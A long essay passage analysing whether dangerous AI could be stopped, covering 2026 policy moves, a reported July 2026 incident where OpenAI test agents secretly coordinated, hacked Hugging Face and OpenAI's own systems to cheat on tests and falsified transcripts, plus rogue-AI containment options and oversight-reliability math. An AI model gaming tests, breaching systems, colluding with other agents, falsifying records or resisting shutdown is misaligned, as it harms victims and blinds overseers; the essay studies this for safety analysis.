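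The American government chose self-regulation. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it sets no limit on how capable an AI may be.

The United States and China went a little further than they had before. In September they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a dialogue that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 19 November Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes. According to the official Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans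 Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi also called for cooperation to keep AI under human control.

This understanding is narrow and informal. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. Either country could still build a superintelligence under it, as long as a person approved the system's military decisions. Bessent also insisted that the United States must stay ahead in AI. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump would accept "reasonable" regulation, but not if it destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Days later, the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The idea has therefore reached Congress, but her call does not show that it has much support there.

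Governments have also done more to control chips. In November the United States and nine partners agreed to protect AI supply chains and work together against smuggling, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Some of the export controls and customs checks used for this could also support a worldwide ban, but for now they mainly protect the partners' own position, and China objects to closed groups of this kind.

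MIRI's drafters do not expect governments to adopt their agreement all at once, and they suggest starting with transparency and trust-building measures. A working US–China incident channel would be such a start, but according to the same VOA report, it was not yet operating in mid-November, and the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

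## Could a dangerous AI be stopped once it is running?

If governments fail to stop someone from building a dangerous AI, people might still switch it off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, suggested that people would notice an AI wiping out humanity and turn off the computers. This assumes both that they would notice and that they would still be able to turn the computers off. Whether they could depends on how capable the AI is, how many machines it runs on and who is trying to stop it.

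### The checkpoints argument

Schmidt's question is part of a wider argument that Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. According to this argument, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it reach weapons of mass destruction, and lose the ability to shut it down. People could intervene at each checkpoint, so they can prevent the catastrophe.

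Steven Pinker says the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and three co-authors argue that an AI would preserve people because it would need them to supply its electricity, chips and data centres, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that a superintelligence could be stopped once it exists. It could earn money on financial markets, impersonate people, and break into military networks. It could prepare for a shutdown by storing copies of itself, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage. They think stopping before one is built is more promising, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and every competitor would have to stop. When the Future of Life Institute called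 for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined it.

These objections assume an AI far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking. They are weaker against a system that is only as good as a skilled person, or that is excellent at hacking but poor at everything else. But the argument has other problems. An AI that needed people to run its power stations would have a reason to delay harming them, but not to leave them alone for good. Some checkpoints may also be hard to see, and people can't use an opportunity to intervene if they don't know about it. For example, nobody will ever decide to automate the whole economy, because companies will automate one job at a time.

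### What stopping an AI requires

To stop a running AI, people have to notice that something is wrong, work out which system is responsible, find every computer it runs on, and disable it there. If the AI runs only in its developer's data centre, noticing is the hardest part, because harmful actions may look like the work the developer asked for. Once the developer knows, the developer can end the program or cut the power.

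All four tasks become harder once copies of the AI run elsewhere. Noticing them depends on thousands of network operators, each of whom sees only a small part of the activity. Investigators may not be able to tell a rogue AI from a hostile state's hackers. To locate the copies, they would need to know who is running what on which chips. Leading models need specialised chips with a lot of memory, which narrows the search, but companies around the world own millions of those chips. Disabling the copies requires legal authority or technical access in many countries.

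Responders also have to destroy copies of the AI faster than it can make them. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and the number doubles every day. If responders then destroy 40 per cent of them each day, the total still grows by 20 per cent a day. If they destroy 60 per cent, the total shrinks by 20 per cent a day, and they need about a month to get down to the last copy. If they miss that one, there will be 1,000 again ten days later. A shortage of suitable chips would eventually limit real copying, but the AI could still recover from a search that missed only a few copies.

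### What happened in July 2026

The best evidence on how well developers do these things comes from OpenAI's attempt to measure its models' hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work separately on test problems, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had received problems that were accidentally impossible to solve, and they were looking for a way to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test scored their answers.

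| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents start the message board that they later use to organise the attack |
| 9 | First hostile action that Hugging Face later reconstructed |
| 11 | Most agents on the board are attacking Hugging Face by the afternoon |
| 12 | Many of the agents' runs end |
| 13 | Last hostile action that Hugging Face reconstructed |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
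| 19 | OpenAI discovers that its agents have also broken into its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI realises that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI makes this public |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before the developer did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. Its monitoring system used language models to pick out important security signals from routine activity, according to SecurityBrief UK, and the company later used AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events.

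Accounts differ on how long this took. The disclosure, dated Thursday 16 July, says Hugging Face detected the attack "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on 13 July, that puts the detection around 11 July. Hugging Face later estimated that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems, so on either account it noticed within a few days.

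OpenAI took longer, although Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that there had been warning signs weeks earlier. The agents had also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 16 July whether it had been a victim. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's agents had taken. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident. Attributing the main attack, which happened on 11 July, had taken about nine days. An AI that doubled its copies daily could have turned one copy into 500 in that time.

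It is less clear what ended the attack. Tom's Hardware credits Hugging Face, which used a Chinese open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, to help. But many of the agents' runs had stopped early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why. Perhaps most of the attacking agents disappeared when their runs ended, and Hugging Face then expelled the rest. OpenAI can't have ended the runs to protect Hugging Face, because it did not yet know that its agents were involved. Axios reports that agents were still finding weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment on 19 July.

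OpenAI could have shut the models down, since it was running the test itself, but it didn't know that it needed to. OpenAI claims in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have classified the attack as unsafe. If so, it could catch similar attacks by using those safeguards in its internal tests. It also plans to monitor its agents' written reasoning and centralise incident response.

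Monitoring of this kind depends on accurate records, however, and the agents had worked out how to falsify theirs. METR found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked. Its three investigators, one of them from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to study. They had to rely on other AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the analysis.

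### Other break-ins, and what they cannot show

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April, so some of those break-ins may have gone undisclosed for three months or more. A test run normally ends when its time or budget runs out, so a break-in can end before anyone notices it, and the fact that it ended doesn't show that anyone stopped it.

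METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Nobody knows how many others went unnoticed, so we can't calculate what share of such incidents people catch. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data. The researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

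None of these cases involved an AI that was stronger than its overseers and determined to keep running. The agents in July were trying to pass a test. They left a long record of their plans, and their models ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written before the attack, judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that for that to happen, an AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding what it does and resisting shutdown.

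The failures are therefore more informative than the successes. A company that took more than a week to trace an attack by agents that barely hid from it would probably take longer with agents that hid well. Hugging Face detected the July attack, but that doesn't show it could detect a superintelligence. Developers can correct some of these failures, though. OpenAI, for example, has since started looking for attacks of this kind.

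### Could governments or network operators stop it?

When an AI escapes its developer's control, governments may have to act before they know what they are facing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that the research organisation RAND ran in 2025 to test this. Fifty current and former officials and policy analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, they first heard that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

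If China was to blame for the attack, the players would treat it as an act of war and prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was to blame, they would need China's help at once to isolate networks. They could hardly do both, so a wrong guess might start a war and let the AI spread further. This is a strong reason to get the planned US–China incident channel working before a crisis.

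The players found some measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure, isolating suspect data centres and preparing to disable robots and self-driving vehicles. But they thought the government was poor at shutting such systems down. It lacked a list of the most vulnerable ones and would need help from the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. Some players wanted manufacturers to build in physical off switches, because an AI that had taken over a machine might ignore an order sent over the network. The role-play shows that experienced officials thought many preparations were missing, but it can't show how a real government would perform, and its scenario assumed that the AI had already spread.

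*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do quickly and on its own in an even worse case, in which an AI has spread worldwide, can survive without people to maintain it, and is about to cause a catastrophe.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 explosions to produce strong pulses over a tenth of the world's land. Many computers might survive because buildings would shield them. The pulses would also damage the power grids people need to fight back, and other nuclear states might think they were under attack and retaliate. He considers this option unlikely to be viable.

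Another option is to shut down the internet, but no government controls enough of it to do this alone. It has more than 1,000 exchange points and several hundred undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks, and its operators designed it to keep working when parts fail. A shutdown would also disrupt services such as banking and public safety. Even if it worked, it would only slow the AI's copying and make it harder for the copies to coordinate. Responders would still have to find and delete every copy, without the internet to help organise the search.

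Vermeer concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide. This conclusion doesn't apply to an AI that is still in one building, because he deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre. He thinks those measures are probably essential to any wider plan. The first hours or days could therefore matter more than anything governments do later, and OpenAI needed nine days in July.

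People could also protect the targets instead of hunting for the AI. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND proposal to make critical infrastructure secure enough to withstand a superintelligence. If this worked, it would also protect people from a company or government that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power. But the defences would have to cover every route to a catastrophe, and fixing the flaws in a power station's software wouldn't stop an AI from deceiving its staff.

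### Could rival AIs keep it in check?

When OpenAI was founded in 2015, Sam Altman argued that many AIs would probably work together to stop the occasional bad one, just as most people restrain the few who are dangerous. This balance-of-power argument requires that no AI is far ahead of the rest. Many systems could then watch for trouble, and the defenders would own most of the computers. If a thousand AIs opposed one rogue of equal ability, making all of them, including the rogue, ten times more capable would barely change the odds.

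Competition might also expose dangerous AIs early. An AI that expected a more powerful rival within months might try to seize control while its chances were still poor. If it failed without doing too much harm, people would have a warning and time to improve their defences.

The July attack gives this argument some support, since Hugging Face needed AI to detect and reconstruct thousands of rapid actions. Vermeer suggests going further, with programs that would hunt down a rogue AI and delete it, or copy themselves and use up the computing power it needs. These programs could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines. But programs restricted enough for people to control might be too weak to stop the rogue AI, and with fewer restrictions they could go rogue themselves.

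A balance of power among AIs would not survive an intelligence explosion in which one AI left the others far behind. Even without such an explosion, the defenders might share the rogue AI's flaws. If three guards each miss 10 per cent of attacks, all three will miss the same attack one time in a thousand if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they have the same blind spot. Copies of a single model share nearly all their weaknesses, and different companies train their models with similar methods on much the same text.

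The AIs could also cooperate with one another against people. In July agents running on several OpenAI models began working together, without being told to, within hours of finding the message board. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group. But these agents came from the same company and had similar goals, so their behavior is weaker evidence that AIs from rival companies with conflicting goals would cooperate. Those AIs might still prefer a bargain to a damaging fight, and Salib expects AIs to be good at keeping such agreements.

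If the AIs fought instead, people could be the victims, because they depend on the power grids, satellites and factories that each side would want to capture or destroy. An AI that did not care about human survival would have no reason to spare people. Rivalry between hostile AIs might prevent any one of them from ruling the world, but everyone could still die.

Attack may also be easier than defence. In computer security, an attacker needs only one weakness, but a company that repairs a weakness can send the repair to every customer within hours. Defence is harder in biology, where defenders would have to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and deliver it to billions of people while an engineered pathogen spread. If attack is much easier in even one field where an attack could kill everyone, having many more defenders may not be enough.

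The balance-of-power argument is most convincing when the AIs are about equally capable, have different weaknesses, and mostly have human survival as a goal. Without that goal, the argument depends on hostile AIs happening to restrain one another in ways that also protect people.

### Could one trusted AI stop all the others?

People could give one AI the power to stop the rest, instead of relying on a balance. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build a global "AI Nanny" to delay superintelligence until people understood it better. The Nanny would be more intelligent than people, but not enormously so. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, command a large force of robots, and prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its mission. It would be strongly disinclined by design to change its goals or make itself much more intelligent.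 After a fixed period, at most 200 years in Goertzel's sketch, it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for a single decisive intervention, which he calls a "pivotal act". If a careful company builds the first powerful AI safely but uses it only for harmless work, a less careful competitor may build an unsafe one a few months later. The safe AI therefore has to do something large enough to stop the competitors. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's example is an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips that companies use to train AI. He uses the example to show roughly how much power the AI would need, and does not recommend the act itself.

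A pivotal act would not need a permanent ruler, but its effects might not last. Companies could rebuild their chip factories, so the AI would have to intervene again or people would have to use the delay to solve the underlying problem. The Nanny could keep watch for as long as it stayed in power, but its surveillance could make tyranny permanent.

Both proposals require a trustworthy powerful AI to exist first. An AI that can find and stop every other project in the world has the abilities that would make an unfriendly AI dangerous. If its developers got its goals wrong, they would have built the unfriendly AI they feared and given it the means to eliminate its rivals. Goertzel's restrictions don't avoid this problem, because engineers would need to know how to make a very capable AI keep its goals without trying to become more intelligent. Yudkowsky hopes it would be easier to make an AI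 safe for one limited task than to give it good goals in general, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to do even the first.

A guardian would still have an advantage, because developers would have to make only one AI safe instead of every powerful system. But its chance of success can't be higher than the chance that its makers solve the alignment problem for it, and they would have to do so before anyone else built a dangerous AI.

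Other people would also have to tolerate the plan. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has objected that a company planning to disable everyone else's computers would alarm its competitors and make them less willing to cooperate on safety. Governments ready to sabotage a rival's superintelligence would have even more reason to attack a project whose stated purpose was to stop theirs.

The guardian would also need an off switch, to be used if its makers had made a mistake or its term had ended. But anyone who wanted to build a forbidden AI would try to use that switch first. The guardian would therefore have to resist every illegitimate attempt to shut it down and allow every legitimate one, even when it believed that shutting down would leave humanity in danger.

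## How reliable must the stopping be if it has to work every time?

Stopping one dangerous AI is not enough if developers go on building others. Suppose that *n* dangerous AIs appear over the years, that people stop each one with probability *q*, and that the attempts are independent of one another. The probability of stopping them all is then

*q*^*n*.

If *q* is 99 per cent and there are 100 attempts, the probability of stopping them all is only about 37 per cent. If *q* is 99.9 per cent, it is about 90 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of stopping all 100, *q* has to be about 99.95 per cent, or one failure in roughly 2,000 attempts. Engineers sometimes count reliability in "nines of reliability", where 99 per cent is two nines and 99.9 per cent is three. Each further nine makes failures ten times rarer. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues that systems that could cause an existential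 catastrophe need ever more nines, because humanity cannot tolerate even one such catastrophe.

The formula treats every failure as fatal. If only one escaped AI in ten destroyed humanity, the chance of surviving 100 attempts with a *q* of 99 per cent would rise from 37 to 90 per cent. Limiting the damage from an escape can therefore help as much as preventing more escapes.

### What if the method has a hidden flaw?

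People would probably use the same method many times, so one flaw could affect every attempt. Suppose a shutdown method is equally likely to work every time or to have a flaw and work only 90 per cent of the time. Its average success rate is 95 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 95 per cent chance of success, the probability of stopping all 100 AIs would be 0.6 per cent. But here it is about 50 per cent, roughly the chance that the method has no flaw, because a flawed method would almost certainly fail to stop at least one.

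After the first few dozen attempts, additional ones barely change the probability of stopping them all, which is 50.3 per cent for 50 attempts and 50 per cent for 1,000. A method with an 80 per cent chance of being sound would raise that probability to 80 per cent. Doubt about whether a method works at all is therefore a bigger concern than the number of AIs it will have to stop.

Real methods probably lie between the two cases. An off switch might fail against every AI clever enough to disable it, but whether inspectors find a hidden data centre depends partly on luck each time.

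### Could oversight last for thousands of years?

Cappelen and colleagues think human oversight of extremely powerful AI would probably fail in the long run, because nobody can make the people and devices it depends on perfectly reliable.

But over a few thousand years, oversight would have to be almost perfect. With a 0.1 per cent chance of fatal failure each year, humanity would have only a 5 per cent chance of lasting 3,000 years. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would require cutting the yearly risk to about one in 58,000. The risk could also grow as AI became more capable. If the chance of failure began at 0.1 per cent and grew by a twentieth with each attempt, the chance of stopping 100 AIs in a row would be about 7 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if the risk stayed constant.

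Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, compare reliably stopping dangerous AI to hitting a small target in darts. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of the board can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and smaller targets are harder still. Doing damage doesn't require such precision. They conclude that it will be hard for safety measures to keep up with AI's ability to do damage, even if both improve.

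Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that even if AI helps with the defence and the defenders are ahead most of the time, the balance would fluctuate, because new abilities will sometimes appear before anyone knows how to control them. If this happened once a century, with a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity each time, and the risk were otherwise zero, humanity's chance of surviving 3,000 years would be about 21 per cent.

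Success in making AI safe may also undermine that safety. Researchers with a perfectly safe system would probably try to make it more powerful, and they might accept slightly less control in return for much more power. Cappelen and colleagues point out that developers have already had AI systems with almost no chance of causing serious harm many times, and kept pushing for more capable ones.

### Does it have to last that long?

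This case depends heavily on the assumption that people must keep stopping dangerous AIs for thousands of years. If they had to do so for only 20 years, until they had built an AI they could trust to take over the task, a 95 per cent chance of success would require a yearly risk of failure of no more than about one in 390. That is still demanding, but it is 150 times the yearly risk allowed over 3,000 years.

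But someone then has to build the trustworthy AI. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues discuss "scalable oversight", in which each trusted AI helps people test a more capable one. They say that whether this will work is an open empirical question. The method can also fail if a single AI is vetted incorrectly. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of correctly vetting the next, ten generations would all succeed only about 60 per cent of the time.

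Another reply is that defences may improve faster than threats. If the yearly risk began at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth every year, humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely, because the risk would shrink too quickly to add up to much. If the risk stayed at 1 per cent, humanity would almost certainly die out within 3,000 years. The objection about fluctuations applies here only if the bad periods stay dangerous, since the total risk can stay small if each bad period is less dangerous than the last.

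People could also learn from a partial failure, since a rogue AI that caused a limited disaster could expose a weakness before a more powerful AI exploited it. But Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures might then do harm by postponing the first disaster (they count any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths). They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall further. Likewise, if AI is certain to cause a disaster, a safety measure that delays it may mean that a more powerful AI causes it.

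This argument is weaker if a disaster is not certain, since a safety measure might prevent it. A delay could also give people time to improve their defences. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that better defences would have to pass through the same fallible people and institutions, and that repairing damage is harder than preventing it, like undoing the ripples from a stone thrown into a pond. That is a good reason not to rely on repair, but it doesn't show that a small early disaster is better than none, because people may learn little from such a disaster. Even after the break-ins of July 2026, the companies resumed developing the systems they had paused.

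If there are many superintelligences, humanity might survive even if some are bad. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of being trustworthy. If there is only one, humanity has a 30 per cent chance of survival. If there are many and they bargain, the trustworthy ones might end up with about 30 per cent of the world's resources, enough for people to live on. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a simple model of this kind, but warn that it fails if the AIs fight rather than bargain, and that the trustworthy ones might be less capable because making them safe reduces their performance somewhat.

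### What are the chances if there are several layers?

Oversight doesn't have to succeed if something else has already kept humanity safe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare their four layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Each forecaster in the table gives the chance that each layer works if the layers above it have failed. The bottom row is the product of the four chances of failure.

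| Chance that the layer works | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **AI destroys humanity** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

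The forecasters are invented, and nobody measured the probabilities they assign to each layer. Modest differences over each layer multiply, so the pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5 per cent. If the two plateaus together have an 80 per cent chance of saving humanity, for example, alignment and oversight together need at least a 75 per cent chance of doing so to keep the risk from exceeding 5 per cent.

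However, one very reliable layer would be enough to keep the risk low. If any layer had a 95 per cent chance of working after the earlier ones had failed, the risk would be at most 5 per cent, however bad the others were. Svarc asks whether the challenges to each story are strong enough to make the optimist's confidence in it unreasonable. To show that the risk is above 5 per cent, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have to cast serious doubt on all four stories.

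Dung treats the result as an upper bound because the list of survival stories may be incomplete. He also suggests adding up the probabilities of specific ways AI could destroy humanity. That list may be incomplete too, so the sum is a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeded the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

### Why must the probabilities be conditional?

Any estimate of the chance that oversight works must assume that AI has become extremely powerful, no ban has held and the AI's goals are dangerous. Someone who thinks oversight would work in half of all futures may be including many in which AI is weak and easy to control. Those futures are irrelevant here, because in them humanity already survives because AI hit a technical plateau.

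A common cause can make several layers fail together. Suppose there are four layers and two equally likely scenarios. If AI progress is slow and countries cooperate, each layer has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If progress is fast and countries race, each has a 90 per cent chance. Each layer's overall chance of failing is therefore 50 per cent. If the failures were independent, the probability that all four fail would be 6.25 per cent, but here it is about 33 per cent. Once the first layer has failed, the dangerous scenario is probably the real one, so the second layer has only an 18 per cent chance of working. If each earlier layer has failed, the chance is 11 per cent for the third and 10 per cent for the fourth.

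A shared flaw lowers the chance of survival here because one working layer is enough, and the flaw makes the layers more likely to fail together. It raised the chance of stopping all 100 AIs in the earlier example because every attempt had to succeed, which is more likely when the outcomes are linked.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say the challenges to their stories are structurally independent, but they admit that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. An AI in conflict with people is harder to align and control. Competition between countries could also weaken both a ban and the oversight that follows it. This makes the moderate optimist's estimate of 50 per cent for every layer more optimistic than it looks, because the last layer must still have a 50 per cent chance of working after the other three have failed.

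Technical safety methods can share weaknesses, just as AI guards can. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined whether seven conditions might defeat each of seven ways of training AI to be safe. The methods that need few resources to use now, such as training on human ratings, shared almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven methods were vulnerable to an AI that behaved well in training but applied the wrong lesson in new situations. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. It leaves out monitoring, which they think may be useful because it works differently.

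A less reliable method can therefore be the better addition. Suppose existing defences miss 10 per cent of attacks. A new defence that misses only 5 per cent, all of which the existing defences also miss, would let 5 per cent through. One that misses 30 per cent for unrelated reasons would let through only 3 per cent. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises the Swiss cheese model for treating failures as random, when they depend on how a system is built. It prefers designs in which the hazard does not exist, and the closest equivalent for superintelligence might be not building it.

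### What happens when other catastrophes are added?

The table leaves out the chance that something else destroys humanity before the layers are tested. Call that probability *b*, and the probability from the table *D*. If *D* assumes that no earlier catastrophe has occurred, then

P(destroyed by AI) = (1 − *b*)*D*

P(destroyed by either) = *b* + (1 − *b*)*D*.

At Ord's hazard rate and with a 24-year median for AGI, *b* is about 3 per cent. The moderate optimist's probability of destruction by AI then falls from 6.25 to 6.1 per cent, but the total rises to 9.1 per cent. The pessimist's total rises by only one percentage point, to 66.6 per cent. The strong optimist's total rises from 0.01 to 3 per cent, and almost none of it comes from AI. Even at the much lower hazard rate implied by superforecasters' estimates, a strong optimist about AI should worry roughly thirty times as much about other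 dangers as about AI.

If the moderate optimist had already counted that 3 per cent as part of the technical plateau, the probability of destruction by AI would stay at 6.25 per cent and the total would be 9.25 per cent.

### What evidence would show that stopping is reliable?

A run of successes could support a high *q*, but it would have to be very long. If *q* were only 99 per cent, 299 successes in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time, so such a run would be good evidence that *q* is higher. By the same standard, it takes 29 successes in a row to support a *q* above 90 per cent, 2,995 for 99.9 per cent and about 6,000 for 99.95 per cent. With one failure, it would take about 4,700 attempts to support a *q* above 99.9 per cent.

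The number of successes needed also depends on what people believed beforehand. For the method that was equally likely to be sound or flawed, 28 successes would raise the probability that it is sound to 95 per cent. But someone who began by thinking every value of *q* equally likely would need about 1,900 successes to be 95 per cent confident of stopping all of the next 100 AIs. After 100 successes, they should think there is about an even chance of stopping all of the next 100.

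These figures apply only if the tests resemble the real task. Thousands of successful shutdowns of today's coding agents would be weak evidence that we could stop an AI that understood the switch and wanted to keep running. Better evidence would come from tests in which skilled people, or AIs trained for the purpose, tried to escape detection and the responders had no warning. To test a ban, governments could hide chips from their own inspectors and count how many the inspectors found. In both cases the testers would know how many attempts there had been, which nobody knows for the incidents of 2026.

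Testers should also try the defences together. If two monitors each miss 10 of 100 staged attacks and their failures are independent, about one attack will get past both. If eight get past both, the second monitor adds very little.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) discusses "safety cases", in which a developer must present a structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough. Regulators already require them in fields such as aviation. A safety case can combine test results with knowledge of how a method works, which helps when nobody can run thousands of realistic trials. But it may leave out important dangers, and the report suggests that outside experts write an opposing case for the risks.

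*The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that checking whether a very capable AI's errors are rare enough becomes computationally intractable just as society needs them to be rarer. Even if this is right, it applies only to methods that rely on verifying how the AI will behave. Counting chips or keeping a data centre disconnected does not require such verification, although an AI that is already running may find ways round both.

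## Does holding AI back give other catastrophes more time?

Even a perfect halt on AI would leave humanity exposed to pathogens, nuclear war and every other danger for as long as it lasted. At Ord's hazard rate of 0.09 per cent a year, the chance of an existential catastrophe from another cause is about 4 per cent during a 50-year halt and 59 per cent during a 1,000-year halt. At the superforecasters' rate, the chances are 0.4 and 8 per cent respectively.

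The risk of other catastrophes counts against halting AI only if AI would have reduced that risk, since people would face it with or without a halt. But many writers expect a superintelligence with good goals to prevent wars and pandemics. If they are right, stopping every AI makes it more likely that something else destroys humanity.

### State risks, step risks and the order of arrival

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the distinction between state risks, which build up with time, and step risks, which people face once, when a new technology arrives. Ten more years without superintelligence add ten years of state risk. They do not add to the step risk from AI, and may reduce it if researchers use the time well.

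Other technologies bring step risks too, so the order in which they arrive matters. One reason to want superintelligence first is that a safe one could protect people from dangerous nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would not protect them from a dangerous superintelligence. Suppose AI has a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity and nanotechnology a 5 per cent chance. Humanity's chance of surviving is 80 per cent if AI comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, but 76 per cent if nanotechnology comes first, because humanity then has to survive both.

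However, McAleese points out that hurrying AI so that it arrives before nanotechnology leaves less time to make it safe. In the example, letting nanotechnology come first would be better if the extra time reduced the risk from AI to below about 16 per cent.

Bostrom also proposed "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This could change the order in which technologies arrive without making AI arrive sooner. The scientists who asked their colleagues not to build mirror-image bacteria were in effect doing this. McAleese warns that it would be hard to get enough countries to cooperate on all the dangerous technologies at once.

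### The timing rule

Binder published a minimal model of this trade-off in 2021, which Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises before presenting his own. Suppose people launch a superintelligence at time *t*, and it is catastrophic with probability *p*(*t*). If it is not, it ends all other existential risks. Humanity must survive the wait and then the launch, and the probability of both is

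*e*^(−*ht*) · (1 − *p*(*t*)).

Waiting a little longer has a cost and a benefit. In each short interval d*t*, other catastrophes reduce the probability of success by a fraction *h* d*t*. Meanwhile *p* falls, which raises the probability of surviving the launch by a fraction −*p*′ d*t* / (1 − *p*), where *p*′ is the rate at which *p* changes. The best moment to launch comes when the cost and the benefit are equal:

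−*p*′ = *h*(1 − *p*).

If *p* keeps falling at a constant proportional rate *r*, this happens when *p* reaches *h* / (*h* + *r*).

For example, let *p* start at 20 per cent and fall by 5 per cent of its value each year, and let *h* be 0.0009, which is Ord's rate. The best time to launch is then when *p* has fallen to about 1.7 per cent, which takes just under 48 years. Humanity's chance of survival would be 94 per cent with a launch at that time, compared with 80 per cent with an immediate launch. Launching 40 years too early would reduce the chance to 86 per cent, and 40 years too late to 92 per cent. It would not fall back to 80 per cent until the delay had lasted almost 250 years.

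The result is different for someone who cares only about their own survival. Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left, which corresponds to a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent. The first year of waiting raises the chance of surviving a launch from 80 to 81 per cent, a proportional gain of about 1.3 per cent. Because this gain is smaller than the risk of dying during that year, it is best for that person not to wait.

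A government could face a similar temptation. If it saw a 1 per cent yearly risk of being destroyed by its enemies, and cared only about avoiding that, it would wait just four years in this example before launching an AI with a 16 per cent chance of killing everyone.

The best wait also depends on how fast AI becomes safer. For a starting risk of 20 per cent, the table compares the wait that, at Ord's rate, gives humanity the best chance of survival with Bostrom's figure for the wait that gives people alive today the longest life expectancy.

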